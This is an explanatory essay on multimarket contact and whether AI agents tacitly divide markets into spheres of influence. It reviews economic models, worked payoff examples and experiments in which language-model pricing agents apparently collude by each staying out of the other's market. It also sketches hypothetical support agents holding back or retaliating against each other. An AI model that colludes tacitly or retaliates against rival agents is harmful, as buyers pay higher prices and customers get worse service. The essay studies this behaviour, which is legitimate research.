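# Whether AI agents that meet in many domains tacitly divide them into spheres of influence

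## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Firms that sell in several markets often meet the same rivals in each of them. Economists call this multimarket contact, and since the 1950s some have argued that it softens competition, because a firm that attacks a rival in one market risks retaliation in all the others, so each may leave the other's strongest markets alone. Software agents are programs that repeatedly choose actions with little human supervision. They now set prices and carry out tasks for companies, and they can also meet the same counterparts in many places. Economists and computer scientists have begun to test in simulations whether such agents divide markets between them without any agreement to do so. The same question applies to work that has no price.

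The smallest case has two agents and two goods. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) put two copies of one language model in charge of two simulated firms, each able to produce both goods. In the run they describe in most detail, each agent ended up as the only supplier of one good. Agents that had left a market never returned, although returning would have raised their short-run profit. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood a return would provoke retaliation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models in markets, describes the same experiment as each firm withdrawing from the good that the other could make more cheaply. These are different explanations for staying out of a market, and a record of which firm sold which good is consistent with both.

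### Repeated games and the reason to hold back

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice every round and can base their actions on what happened in earlier rounds. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The competitive benchmark is the equilibrium of a single round played as if no others followed.

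In the experiment, each agent could make one good at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50, and the price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. In the single-round equilibrium, each agent sells about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, at a price of about 63, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each agent sells only its cheaper good and supplies what a monopolist would, 60 units, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. An agent can then earn another 200 by also selling 20 units of the other good.

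Whether the 200 is worth taking depends on what follows. Suppose the return ends the arrangement and both agents revert to the single-round equilibrium for good. The agent that went back gains 200 once and loses about 356 in every later round. The discount factor, written δ, is the present value of one unit of payoff received a round later, so the later losses are equivalent to losing 356 × δ/(1 − δ) today. That loss exceeds 200 whenever δ is above 0.36, the critical discount factor for this example. An agent that gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one therefore does better to stay out.

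Economists call such an outcome tacit collusion when it holds prices above, or output below, the competitive level without communication or agreement. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that the term is misleading for lawyers, and they suggest "tacit coordination" as the better legal term. They set two conditions on the retaliation that sustains it. The deviator must lose more from the retaliation than it gained by deviating, and the retaliating firm must have an interest in carrying it out once the deviation has happened. They also concede that theory gives little guidance on which industries will settle on a collusive equilibrium. The same caution applies to the two goods above. Staying out is an equilibrium for patient agents, but so is competing in both goods for ever, and the arithmetic does not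 determine which of them a pair of agents will reach.

### Edwards and the live-and-let-live argument

In the example, the agent that goes back loses mainly in its home market, where the rival reappears. The economist Corwin Edwards set out this cross-market logic for large diversified companies in *Conglomerate Bigness as a Source of Power* (1955). The interests of such companies touch in many places, he wrote, so a company that attacks a rival in one place will usually gain little compared with what it could lose through "retaliatory action by that enterprise at many other points of contact". This gives each company an incentive "to live and let live". The restraint he had in mind went well beyond prices. A company might decline to make a product that a large rival had developed, leave the rival's patents unchallenged even when it believed them invalid, or turn away the rival's important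 customers when they came to it unasked.

Edwards admitted that he could not measure how common any of this was. George Stocking, replying in the same volume, thought ordinary theory already covered the case, since a small number of sellers is enough to produce a live-and-let-live policy, whether or not they are large and diversified. The antitrust scholars Areeda and Turner (1979), in *Conglomerate Mergers*, asked why firm B would not already have made aRprofitable move against firm A in the second market, and why A should believe B would make the move if it would lose B money. B might not have acted yet, they suggested, because it had overlooked its advantage through ignorance and inertia, or because it was the weaker firm in some other market and feared an attack there. They thought both explanations too unlikely to justify a general rule against conglomerate mergers. Bernheim and Whinston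 (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, later worked out formally when contact across markets makes collusion easier.

Rivals practise mutual forbearance when each holds back because an attack in one market could provoke retaliation in another. A sphere of influence is one form this can take. *Operating under the radar in spheres of influence* (Gómez, Orcos and Palomas, 2018) describes it as a set of markets in which rivals grant one leading firm its dominance in exchange for similar treatment in their own markets. The exchange is essential, so a firm that dominates a market because nobody else wants it has no sphere of influence there in this sense. Scholars commonly credit the phrase "sphere of influence" to Edwards, but it does not occur in his chapter. The closest phrase there is "permissible sphere of activity", in a passage about companies that exchange technology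 under explicit agreements.

A sphere of influence can contain rivals. Gimeno (1999), in *Reciprocal threats in multimarket rivalry*, found that airlines used small positions in their rivals' hubs to protect their own hubs. By contrast, Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, model firms that collude by staying out of each other's territory. Computer scientists also use the term in an older, unrelated sense. In *A Multi-agent Based Digital Preservation Model* (2014), for instance, an agent's sphere of influence is the part of the environment that it manages, which does not imply rivalry or exchange.

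### Three explanations for a divided market

Edwards explains this restraint as fear of retaliation. For a software agent, "fear" means only that its choice to stay out of a rival's domain depends on the loss it would expect if it entered. This can be tested in principle, because the agent should enter once the rival can no longer retaliate.

Another possibility is that each agent is simply better at its own domain (any market, group of customers or type of task in which the two can compete). How far such an advantage divides a market depends on how the agents compete. In Lin and colleagues' experiment the agents chose quantities, and with a cost gap of 10 each would still sell 27 units of its higher-cost good in the single-round equilibrium. The advantage alone would therefore shift sales toward the lower-cost agent without dividing the market. But if the agents set prices for identical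 goods, the agent with a cost of 40 could charge just under 50 and take every customer, which would divide the market completely without any forbearance.

The remaining possibility is that the learning process stopped. An agent tries the other domain early on, does badly there, perhaps because its rival was also experimenting, and hardly ever tries again. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports a related distinction used by economists who study pricing algorithms. They call collusion "genuine" when reward and punishment sustain high prices, and "spurious" when the algorithms merely fail to find the undercutting that would be profitable. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, found that simple learning programs still divided groups of customers between them, even though they had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a rival for them.

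These causes can work together. A small cost advantage could determine which agent sells which good, and the threat of retaliation could then keep each agent from selling any of the other's good.

They affect everyone else very differently. Division of labour can be useful. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a study of how agents with different goals can share out work, describes a case in which either agent alone would need four pick-up and put-down operations to reach its goal, but the two together can reach both goals with four in total, leaving nobody worse off.

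Buyers lose in the two-goods example. Economists measure buyers' benefit by consumer surplus, the value buyers place on what they get minus what they pay for it. When the agents move from the single-round equilibrium to monopolising one good each, consumer surplus falls by a third, from about 1,344 to 900 per good. The division lowers production costs, since the cheaper producer now makes every unit, but the sellers keep the saving.

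A rule against market division can therefore go wrong if it ignores why the market is divided. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a simulated market with an automated regulator, whose notices to the firms list "durable market division/specialisation" as a single monitored category. In one notice, the regulator set a firm's penalty at 100% of its profits and advised it to "diversify across commodities". That advice was sound if the firm was colluding, but if the firm specialised because it could produce one good more cheaply than its competitors, the regulator was pushing it to make other goods at a higher cost than necessary.

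Stalled learning is hard to classify because customers may pay prices as high as under collusion even though neither agent is holding back in response to a threat. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites recent warnings against treating high algorithmic prices as proof of collusion. The warning is fair, although high prices hurt customers either way. It suggests that the remedy lies in how the agents learn.

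### The two kinds of agent

Most of the older experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) traces to work by Watkins in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can observe and a column for each action, and every cell holds a running score. Usually it picks the action with the highest score in the current row; sometimes, and less often as time passes, it picks at random in order to explore. After each round it updates the score of the action it took:

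new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the score. The program needs no model of demand or of its rival, but it learns very slowly. The simulations of Xu and colleagues took about five million rounds on average to settle, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* calls learning in live markets impractical for this reason. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, there is also no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Researchers keep returning to it largely because it is simple enough that they can trace why it acted as it did.

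A language-model agent works from text. Its operator writes a prompt stating the goal, and in each round the model receives a record of the market and returns a decision. Lin and colleagues supplied quantities, prices, market shares and profits from the previous 15 rounds, together with a document called "Plans and Insights" that the agent rewrote every round as notes for later rounds. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language-model agents differ from older algorithms because they can describe an opponent in words and choose a price by guessing how that opponent will respond, while older algorithms only apply a fixed rule for updating payoffs. A language-model agent can therefore act on a threat it has never experienced, which a Q-learning program starting from nothing cannot do. It also needs far fewer rounds; Lin and colleagues ran 50. The written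 plans give researchers a stated reason for each decision, although that reason may not be what produced it.

### Entering and retaliating where nothing has a price

Much of what agents do has no price attached. Suppose a company runs two agents from different suppliers on one queue of customer requests and pays each supplier for every request its agent resolves. After some weeks, one agent handles nearly all the billing questions and the other nearly all the technical faults. Entry here means that an agent starts to attempt a type of task it had been leaving to the other, in a way that can take those tasks away, for example by claiming billing requests from the queue or submitting a competing answer. The payoff is whatever the agents' operators reward, which could be a fee, a rating or a larger share of future work.

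Retaliation is harder to define. The natural definition is an action that lowers the entrant's payoff and that the other agent would not have taken without the entry. For example, the other agent might start claiming technical faults or withhold information that the entrant needs. The second condition matters because an agent that has just lost its billing requests has spare capacity and may claim technical faults for that reason alone, which would look much like retaliation to someone watching the queue.

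The conditions for a credible threat apply fairly well to AI agents. Gómez and colleagues require that a firm be able to harm its rival and that it have a relevant presence in a significant number of the rival's markets. Similarly, each of the two support agents must be competent at the other's tasks and have access to them. Each must also have something to lose to the other. If their operator rewards both agents for every request that either resolves, leaving billing to one of them is ordinary coordination. If it rewards them separately and they hold back, some customers with billing questions get worse service than the other agent would have given them.

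Scholars disagree about how far forbearance extends beyond prices. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Competitive Pressure Systems* includes innovation wars, along with price and advertising wars, among the attacks that firms learn to avoid when they operate in each other's markets. Areeda and Turner argued that firms don't hold back on innovation, because a rival can match a price cut almost at once but takes longer to match an invention, which gives the inventor enough time with the reward to make the effort worthwhile. By their reasoning, support agents might hold back from claiming each other's requests, because the other agent can see this and respond within minutes, but still compete hard to become better at the work.

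## How a threat in one market restrains a rival in another

Edwards argued that a company that competes with a rival in many markets has more to lose from attacking it. But a company that expects retaliation everywhere can also attack everywhere, and Bernheim and Whinston worked out when the extra profit from doing so outweighs the extra punishment. In their model, firms repeatedly set prices in several markets at once, and they see all of one another's past prices before each round.

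### The condition in one market

Suppose N firms sell an identical product at the same constant cost per unit, and buyers go to whichever firm charges least. In a single round, the firms undercut one another until the price equals the cost and nobody makes a profit. Over many rounds, each firm can charge the monopoly price and take an equal share of the monopoly profit, as long as the others do the same. If any firm undercuts, they all price at cost from then on. The threat is credible because once the others are pricing at cost, no firm can gain by charging anything else.

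Let the monopoly profit be 1 per round. A firm with a share s of the market earns s in every round, and the present value of that income is s/(1 − δ). If the firm shaves its price slightly, it takes the whole market and earns 1 in that round, then nothing afterwards. It therefore holds back if

s/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which is the same as s ≥ 1 − δ.

So 1 − δ is the smallest share that will keep a firm from cheating. If N firms have equal shares, s is 1/N and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/N. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 1/2, three need 2/3, and ten need 0.9.

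The discount factor, δ, covers the time between an act of cheating and the response to it (Ellison 2022, *Dynamic Competition*, MIT lecture slides). In the lecture, Ellison contrasts mobile-phone companies, which learn of a rival's new price within a week or even a day, with makers of fighter jets, whose orders may come fifteen years apart. A jet maker that breaks a collusive arrangement faces no response for so long that δ is very small. Ellison also thinks the model makes collusion look much too easy. A discount factor of 0.99 is reasonable for a month, and at that value the model would let a hundred firms share a monopoly, which economists don't believe typically happens.

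### Why meeting in more markets may change nothing

Suppose two firms meet in K identical markets, and cheating in any one of them ends collusion in all of them. A firm that cheats should then undercut in all K markets in the same round, because cheating in only one would give up K streams of profit for one market's gain. Lecture notes by the economist Lars Sørgard show that this multiplies both the gain from cheating and the loss that follows by K, so K cancels out. The firms still need a discount factor of at least 1/2, as they would with one market.

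Bernheim and Whinston call this the irrelevance result. It holds when the firms are identical, the markets are identical and the cost per unit doesn't change with output. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, later proved a version in which the firms may differ as long as the markets are identical.

This is a problem for Edwards's live-and-let-live argument. At least in this model, sharing more markets doesn't make firms hold back unless something differs between the markets.

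### Using slack in one market to cover a shortfall in another

Suppose firms 1 and 2 are the only sellers in market A and face a third firm in market B. Monopoly profit is 1 per round in each market, and the discount factor δ is 0.62. Without any link between the markets, the firms can sustain the monopoly price in market A, where two firms need a δ of at least 1/2, but not in market B, where three firms need at least 2/3. An equal third of market B's monopoly profit is worth 0.333/0.38, or 0.88, to each firm, which is less than the 1 it could take by undercutting.

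Firm 3 has no presence in market A, so nothing that happens there can restrain it. To keep it from cheating, the others must leave it at least 1 − δ, or 0.38, of market B. That leaves 0.31 each for firms 1 and 2, and with so small a share they would both cheat if they competed only in market B. But each also has half of market A, which is worth more to it than cheating in market A would be.

| | Value of continuing | Value of cheating | Difference |
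|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 or 2 in market A | 0.50/0.38 = 1.32 | 1 | +0.32 |
| Firm 1 or 2 in market B | 0.31/0.38 = 0.82 | 1 | −0.18 |
| Firm 1 or 2 in both markets | 0.81/0.38 = 2.13 | 2 | +0.13 |
| Firm 3 in market B | 0.38/0.38 = 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

If firms 1 and 2 treat cheating in either market as the end of collusion in both, only the pooled condition in the third row applies to them, and it holds. Buyers in market B then pay the monopoly price because two of the sellers there also meet in the other market. The outsider gets the largest share of market B.

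The arrangement also works for somewhat lower discount factors. In general, firm 3 receives 1 − δ of market B and the other two split the remaining δ, so their pooled condition is (1/2 + δ/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which holds when δ is at least 0.6. Contact therefore matters only when δ is between 0.6 and 2/3, since the pooled condition fails at lower values and market B can sustain collusion by itself at higher ones.

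Slack can also come from faster responses. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998), a US Federal Trade Commission paper, models two firms that meet in two markets. The discount factor between rounds is δ in one market and δ² in the other, as it would be if prices in the second changed half as often. Taken separately, collusion requires δ to be at least 0.5 in the faster market and 0.707 in the slower one. When the markets are pooled, the condition is δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least 0.618. If a firm undercuts in the slower market, its rival can't respond there for two rounds, but it can respond in the faster market after one.

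### Home markets

Pooling also changes how firms can divide their sales, even where the irrelevance result applies. Suppose two identical firms compete in two identical markets. One has 70% of the first market and 30% of the second, and its rival has the reverse. In either market alone, the firm with 30% would cheat unless δ were at least 0.7. When the markets are pooled, each firm's shares add up to one whole market, and the threshold falls back to 1/2. The threshold is also 1/2 if each firm has all of one market and none of the other. But since the firms would earn just as much by sharing both markets equally, they have no particular reason to prefer territories.

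Suppose two firms sell in the same two markets, and each has lower costs in its home market. Each can supply its home market at no cost, but supplying a unit in the other firm's market costs it c, which is between 0 and 1. Buyers in each market will pay up to 1 for one unit. Under competition, the home firm charges just under c, makes every sale and earns about c per round.

If the firms met in only one of these markets, the high-cost firm, however patient, would undercut the home firm's price of 1. Undercutting once would earn it 1 − c, and it would have no future income to lose, because staying out would earn it nothing. To restrain it, the home firm would have to give it a share of the sales.

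With two mirrored markets, each firm has something to lose at home. If both stay out of the other's market, each earns 1 per round. A firm that invades gains 1 − c once, and afterwards competition brings its home profit down from 1 to c, so that it loses 1 − c in every later round. The loss outweighs the gain if

(1 − c) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − c, or δ ≥ 1/2.

The cost difference, c, cancels out. A larger c makes invading less profitable, but it also makes the punishment milder by the same amount, because a home firm with a big cost advantage still does well under competition.

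Sharing each market is harder to sustain than keeping separate territories. In a single market, the home firm needs a share of at least 1 − δ(1 − c), because it would still earn its competitive profit if cooperation ended, and the high-cost firm needs at least 1 − δ. These shares add up to no more than the whole market only if δ is at least 1/(2 − c), which is 0.556 when c is 0.2. Sharing is also wasteful, because at that threshold the high-cost firm makes 44% of the sales, each at an unnecessary cost of 0.2. A firm that shared both markets this way would earn a total of 0.91 per round, compared with 1 from its own territory. When c is 0, the thresholds for sharing and for separate territories are the same and nothing is wasted, as in the irrelevance result.

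Bernheim and Whinston call such mirrored cost differences a "symmetric advantage". In their theory, contact across markets helps firms leave each market to whichever firm can serve it most cheaply, and they note that earlier empirical studies of multimarket firms had already described the behaviour that produces collusive gains in their model. The territories in the example are spheres of influence, although each firm can undercut the other in its market at any time without first having to enter. Byford and Gans instead treat entry as a separate decision.

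The lower-cost firm makes every sale with or without forbearance, just as it did among the price-setting agents whose costs were 40 and 50. Forbearance changes only the price, making it five times as high when c = 0.2.

Software agents can often respond to one another within seconds, which would put δ for a single round very close to 1 if their operators cared about profit over months. The agents would then easily meet every threshold above, including those for a single market, so contact across markets would add little to their ability to keep prices high. It would still affect who sells where. At any discount factor below 1, an agent with no other business at stake will not leave a profitable market to its rival without getting something in return, but two agents with mirrored home markets can each stay out of the other's. If the model applies to such agents at all, contact should matter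 most for whether they divide territories.

### Rewards that level off

The irrelevance result also assumes that a firm values its second million in profit as much as its first. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, argues that managers' incentives, taxes and imperfect financial markets tend to make a firm's objective concave, meaning that each additional unit of profit within a period is worth less to the firm than the one before. How much a firm values profit in one market then depends on how much it earns in the others.

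Suppose a firm earns 0.5 in each of two identical markets, and its payoff each round is the square root of its total profit, so √1 = 1. If it faces different rivals in the two markets, it can cheat in one and keep its income in the other. Its payoff rises to √1.5, or 1.22, for one round and then falls to √0.5, or 0.71, so it keeps colluding only if δ is at least 0.43. If it faces the same rival in both markets, and cheating in one ends collusion in both, it does best to cheat in both, for a payoff of √2, or 1.41, followed by zero. Cheating is then unattractive once δ exceeds 0.29. Contact now helps sustain collusion even though the firms and markets are identical, because the extra profit from cheating in the second market adds less to the payoff than the first, while losing the second market lowers the payoff more than losing the first.

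Spagnolo's evidence for concave objectives comes from how companies pay and judge their managers. In his thesis, *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition* (1999), he cites studies showing that top managers smooth reported income from year to year, which suggests that they dislike uneven profits. He also shows that common bonus contracts can make even full monopoly pricing sustainable at any discount factor. For example, if a bonus stops rising at a target that collusion already meets, the manager gets nothing for the extra profit from cheating.

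An operator could give an AI agent this kind of objective without thinking about rivals, for instance by rewarding it for reaching a monthly sales target but not for sales beyond it. By Spagnolo's reasoning, such an agent would have less to gain from invading a rival's market than one that earned a fixed fee for each sale.

### When demand moves up and down

Changes in demand normally make collusion harder. A firm gains most by undercutting when demand is high, but the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be closer to average. Firms may therefore have to lower their prices in a boom to make cheating less tempting.

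Sekiguchi (2015), in *Multimarket Contact under Demand Fluctuations*, studied this problem for two firms that meet in many markets. In his model, the markets are alike, and demand in each rises and falls independently. The firms can see all past prices, and they learn at the start of each round which markets are in high demand. Below a discount factor of 1/2, no collusion is possible, however many markets there are. Above a second, higher threshold, full collusion is possible with any number of markets, even one. Between the two thresholds, adding markets almost always raises the profit per market.

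Suppose each firm earns 3 in a market under full collusion when demand is high and 1 when it is low, and that both are equally likely. Undercutting when demand is high gains a firm another 3 immediately but loses it an average of 2 in each later round, so full collusion requires δ to be at least 0.6. At δ = 0.55, Sekiguchi's formula gives each firm an average of 1.29 per round in a single market, compared with 2 under full collusion. The average per market rises to 1.80 with two markets and 1.92 with four. A boom in one market tends to coincide with weaker demand in another, so as the number of markets grows, the total a firm could gain by undercutting in any one round varies less relative to its size. Sekiguchi proved that even the shortfall summed over all markets approaches zero as their number increases.

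This matters for the irrelevance result because Sekiguchi's markets are identical in advance and differ only in the luck of each round, yet contact is still useful. Sekiguchi's result depends on that luck being independent across markets. If a recession hit all the markets together, there would be nothing to average out.

### When rivals cannot see each other's prices

Many prices are private, particularly when businesses sell to other businesses. In Thomas's model, two firms cannot see what the other charges, and with probability α nobody buys anything in a round. A firm that sells nothing doesn't know whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. If the firms never responded to a round without sales, cheating would go unpunished, so they must sometimes start a price war even when neither has cheated.

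In one market, collusion now requires δ(1 − α) ≥ 1/2. If demand vanishes in a tenth of rounds, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.556. Price wars also reduce each firm's maximum average profit from 45% to 40% of the monopoly profit available in a good round.

Linking markets carelessly makes collusion more likely to break down in all of them at once. Thomas imagines two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a bad shock that ends collusion there. If the firms keep the markets separate, the chance that collusion ends in both is 1/16, and the chance that it ends in just one is 6/16. If a shock in either market sets off a price war in both, the chance of losing both rises to 7/16.

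Under a better scheme, firms punish lightly when one market has a bad round and severely when both do. Luck alone seldom produces two bad rounds at once, but cheating in both markets always does. The scheme works only if bad rounds are reasonably common. If they are rare, a firm can cheat in one market, count on a normal round in the other, blame bad luck, and be punished only lightly. Thomas found that contact doesn't raise profits when both markets have too little uncertainty. Slack in a market where everyone sees every price may not help firms collude in a market with hidden prices either, because the first market never has the accidental bad rounds the scheme needs. But a market too noisy to sustain any collusion by itself can help firms collude more profitably in another.

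Thomas assumed that the shocks in the two markets are unrelated. He discusses a 1994 paper in which Gertner and McCutcheon had considered shocks that may be related. They found that firms that can't observe demand can gain from linking even identical markets, so the irrelevance result can also fail when information is hidden.

Noise also becomes less of an obstacle when firms meet in more markets. Hitoshi Matsushima studied this case in 2001 for firms that discount the future heavily, and Sekiguchi says the main result concerns profit per market as the number of markets grows. If two firms meet in a hundred independent markets and demand vanishes in about a tenth of them each round, a firm that sells nothing in ten markets has no reason to suspect its rival. Selling nothing in fifty-five would be strong evidence that the rival had undercut it in half of the hundred. Cheating in two or three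 markets could still go unnoticed, but it wouldn't bring in much.

Dividing markets into territories may avoid part of this problem. A secret discount to a shared customer is hard to detect, but a firm usually notices when a rival starts selling in a market it had to itself. The economist George Norman makes this point about agreements not to invade each other's markets, which firms can enforce by responding to an "easily observable deviation". Two software agents that see only their own sales might therefore find it easier to stay out of each other's markets than to hold a common price in a shared one.

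### Hummus and instant coffee

Few studies have measured the pooled conditions in a real industry. Eizenberg and colleagues did so using monthly sales data from January 2012 to July 2015 for packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israeli supermarkets. The same two companies lead both markets, but the smaller firms differ from one market to the other.

Whether a firm would cheat depends on its profit in three situations: while collusion lasts, in the round when it cheats, and after competition returns. To calculate profits at prices nobody had charged, the study estimated how buyers respond to prices and product features, then worked out each company's costs by assuming that the observed prices were competitive. Because each company sells many products, the study also needed a single measure of how collusive a set of prices is. It used κ, the weight that each of the two leaders would give to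 the other's profit when choosing those prices. At κ = 0 the prices are competitive, and at κ = 1 each leader values its rival's profit as much as its own.

They set δ at 0.15, which looks implausibly low for companies that can change their prices every month. They needed a value too low for the leaders to sustain κ = 1 in each market separately, since otherwise contact across markets would add nothing. They acknowledge that a model with permanent punishment produces artificially low thresholds.

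In the month that Eizenberg and colleagues describe in detail, one company could resist cheating up to a κ of about 0.55 in hummus but only about 0.2 in coffee, while the other could resist up to about 0.2 in hummus and 0.6 in coffee. If each market stood alone, the company more tempted to cheat would set the limit, so κ could not exceed about 0.2 in either. Pooling the markets lets each company use its slack in one to cover its shortfall in the other. Eizenberg and colleagues call these opposite strengths "symmetric positioning", and they prove that without it contact has much less scope to raise profits.

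The pattern was present in 42 of the 43 months, but the effect was tiny. At the most profitable sustainable prices, pooling raised the average hummus price by at most 0.6% in any month and the coffee price by at most 0.77%. Profits rose by about 0.5% at most. A later version of the study, *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multimarket Contact*, also puts the potential increase in prices and profits below one percentage point.

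These figures measure what contact could add if the companies made full use of it, whether or not they did. They also depend on the observed prices being competitive. If the two companies were already avoiding full competition, the method would count part of their profit margin as cost, and the estimates could be too high or too low. Still, the study is a useful check on the worked examples, whose numbers make the effect look large. In simulations, Eizenberg and colleagues found that strong symmetric positioning is more likely when buyers clearly prefer one company's brand in one market and the other company's brand in the other. They found no such pattern in hummus and coffee, where the two companies met in both markets but neither had a home market of the kind the territories example assumes.

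## Staying out of a rival's market altogether

In Byford and Gans's model, each round has two stages. Firms first choose which markets to be in, and then, after seeing each other's choices, they compete in those markets. An incumbent can therefore change its price or output before a newcomer sells anything, so the newcomer earns no more than the normal profit of a firm with one competitor. But the incumbent has to wait until the next round to enter the newcomer's own market.

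Byford and Gans study arrangements in which firms respond to which markets their rivals are in, but not to the prices they charge. Within each market, firms compete as they would in a single round, so a firm on its own charges the monopoly price and two firms that meet compete normally. The firms hold back only in choosing which markets to enter. Such an arrangement would work even if firms couldn't see each other's prices.

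### How patient the firms must be

Let π(n) be the profit each firm earns per round in a market with n firms, so π(1) is the monopoly profit. Suppose N identical firms each have one of N identical markets to themselves, and entry costs nothing. If any firm enters another's market, every firm operates in every market from the next round on.

A firm that breaks the arrangement does best to enter all N − 1 of the other markets at once. For one round it earns π(2) in each of them, on top of its usual π(1) at home. After that it earns π(N) in each of the N markets. Staying out is at least as good if

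δ ≥ (N − 1)π(2) / [π(1) + (N − 1)π(2) − Nπ(N)].

With two firms this reduces to

δ ≥ π(2) / [π(1) − π(2)].

So the answer depends on how much two firms earn when they sell in the same market. Byford and Gans compare two standard cases. In the first, Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and each of two competitors earns 4/9 of the monopoly profit if demand is linear and unit costs are constant. In the second, firms set prices for close substitutes, and competition drives π(2) close to zero. For each case, they also consider firms that both sell in every market and jointly keep output low or prices high. The table shows the results for two firms and two markets, with π(1) set to 1.

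| Arrangement | Gain from one round of cheating | Loss in each later round | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, separate territories | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Quantities, both markets shared and output held down | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.53 (9/17) |
| Prices, separate territories | close to 0 | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| Prices, both markets shared and prices held up | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Dividing markets into territories and sharing them earn each firm the same profit while they last, and both end in the same open competition, so they differ only in how much a firm gains by cheating. When firms choose quantities, a firm that overproduces in a shared market raises its profit there only from 1/2 to 9/16, because its extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. A firm that enters a rival's territory gains 4/9. When firms set prices, cheating pays more in a shared market, where a firm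 can cut its price slightly and take every customer before anyone reacts, whereas a firm entering a rival's territory finds that the incumbent has already cut its price almost to cost.

Territories are therefore easier to keep when competition after entry is harsher. But as π(2) approaches zero, a firm gives up almost nothing by staying out, and if it could never recover its entry cost, it would stay out without any threat. Byford and Gans rule this out by assuming that a firm could always recover its entry cost over time, even with every rival present. In real markets, that assumption is most doubtful where competition is fiercest, which is also where tacit division is easiest in their model.

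### Entry costs, numbers and equal territories

A one-off entry cost reduces the gain from cheating. In the quantity example, a cost equal to a fifth of one round's monopoly profit lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.69. A cost on every unit shipped into the other market also reduces that gain, but its overall effect is less clear because it protects the intruder's home market when the rival retaliates. Bhattacharjea and Sinha (2015), in *Multi-market collusion with territorial allocation*, show that a fall in such trade costs can make territories easier to sustain among price-setting firms. Firms may also pay a fixed cost for each market they serve, so each firm pays it twice if they share two markets. Belleflamme and Bloch (2008), in *Sustainable collusion on separate markets*, found that two quantity-setting firms can sustain output quotas more easily than territories when this cost is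 small, and territories more easily than quotas when it is large.

The number of firms matters less than one might expect. Under fierce price competition, firms need almost no patience to keep to their territories, however many firms there are, while ten firms that share a market need a δ of 0.9 to hold up its price. Byford and Gans write that each additional firm makes territories harder to keep, but their formula doesn't always give that result. With linear Cournot competition, the threshold is 0.80 for two firms, 0.78 for three, 0.79 for four and 0.80 for five. A third firm adds another territory to invade, but it also makes the open competition that follows an invasion much less profitable. A 2011 draft by Byford and Gans gave a condition for an extra firm to make collusion harder, and two linear Cournot firms don't meet it. Bhattacharjea and Sinha also prove that more firms can widen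 the scope for collusion.

For the same reason, a merger can make a division harder to sustain. The 2011 draft shows that this happens when two firms merge and neither is the one with the smallest territory. The smallest firm has as much to gain from cheating as before, and fewer rivals are left to punish it. Belleflamme and Bloch separately studied firms that promise not to enter one another's territory. They found that stable alliances must exceed a minimum size, because two firms gain little from such a promise if many others can still enter.

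A more equal split is much easier to sustain. If two Cournot firms divide ten identical markets, they can sustain a five–five split with a δ of at least 0.8. They can't sustain a six–four split however patient they are, because the firm with four markets earns 4 per round from them and would earn 4.44 if both firms sold everywhere. Each firm's share of the divided markets has to be larger than π(2)/π(1), which is 44% here. Harsher competition makes more unequal splits sustainable. If π(2) were only a tenth of π(1), the firms could sustain an eight–two split with a δ of 0.44.

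Symmetry helps firms that keep to separate territories, because each needs a share of roughly equal value and identical markets are the easiest to divide evenly. In the irrelevance result, by contrast, symmetry leaves firms that restrain their prices with nothing to gain from meeting in several markets.

Dividing a market into territories isn't always the most profitable way to collude. *Poaching in collusion* models two firms that can charge nearby and distant customers different prices, where customers may bear an extra cost if they buy from the more distant firm. When that cost is low enough, the firms earn the most by colluding while each sells to both groups, and this is also easier to sustain than dividing the customers. Under some conditions, the firms earn less by dividing customers than by competing.

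### When a firm enters by mistake

If a single intrusion ends the arrangement for good, an accidental one does too. Byford and Gans give the example of an overzealous manager who doesn't know about the arrangement and enters a rival's market without asking. Q-learning programs are designed to explore, and they make this kind of mistake whenever they do.

Firms can limit the damage by punishing for a while and then withdrawing. Under a general response, every firm enters every market for a set number of rounds. Under a targeted response, the intruder and the firms it invaded enter all of one another's markets for one round, and no other firm takes part. Under a proportional response, the victim enters the same fraction of the intruder's markets as the intruder entered of the victim's.

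With two firms, equal territories and rare mistakes, a one-round punishment deters deliberate cheating if δ is at least π(2)/[π(1) − 2π(2)]. This is possible only if π(2) is less than a third of π(1). Under linear Cournot competition π(2) is larger than that, and at a δ of 0.9 the punishment would have to last six rounds. If π(2) is a tenth of π(1), one round is enough at any δ above 0.125.

Proportional response loses less profit when a firm enters a rival's market by mistake. With ten markets each and the same π(2), each firm normally earns 10. Under the targeted response, one mistaken entry leads both firms to spend a round in all twenty markets, earning 2 each. Under the proportional response, the victim enters one market in return, and each firm earns 9.2 during the punishment.

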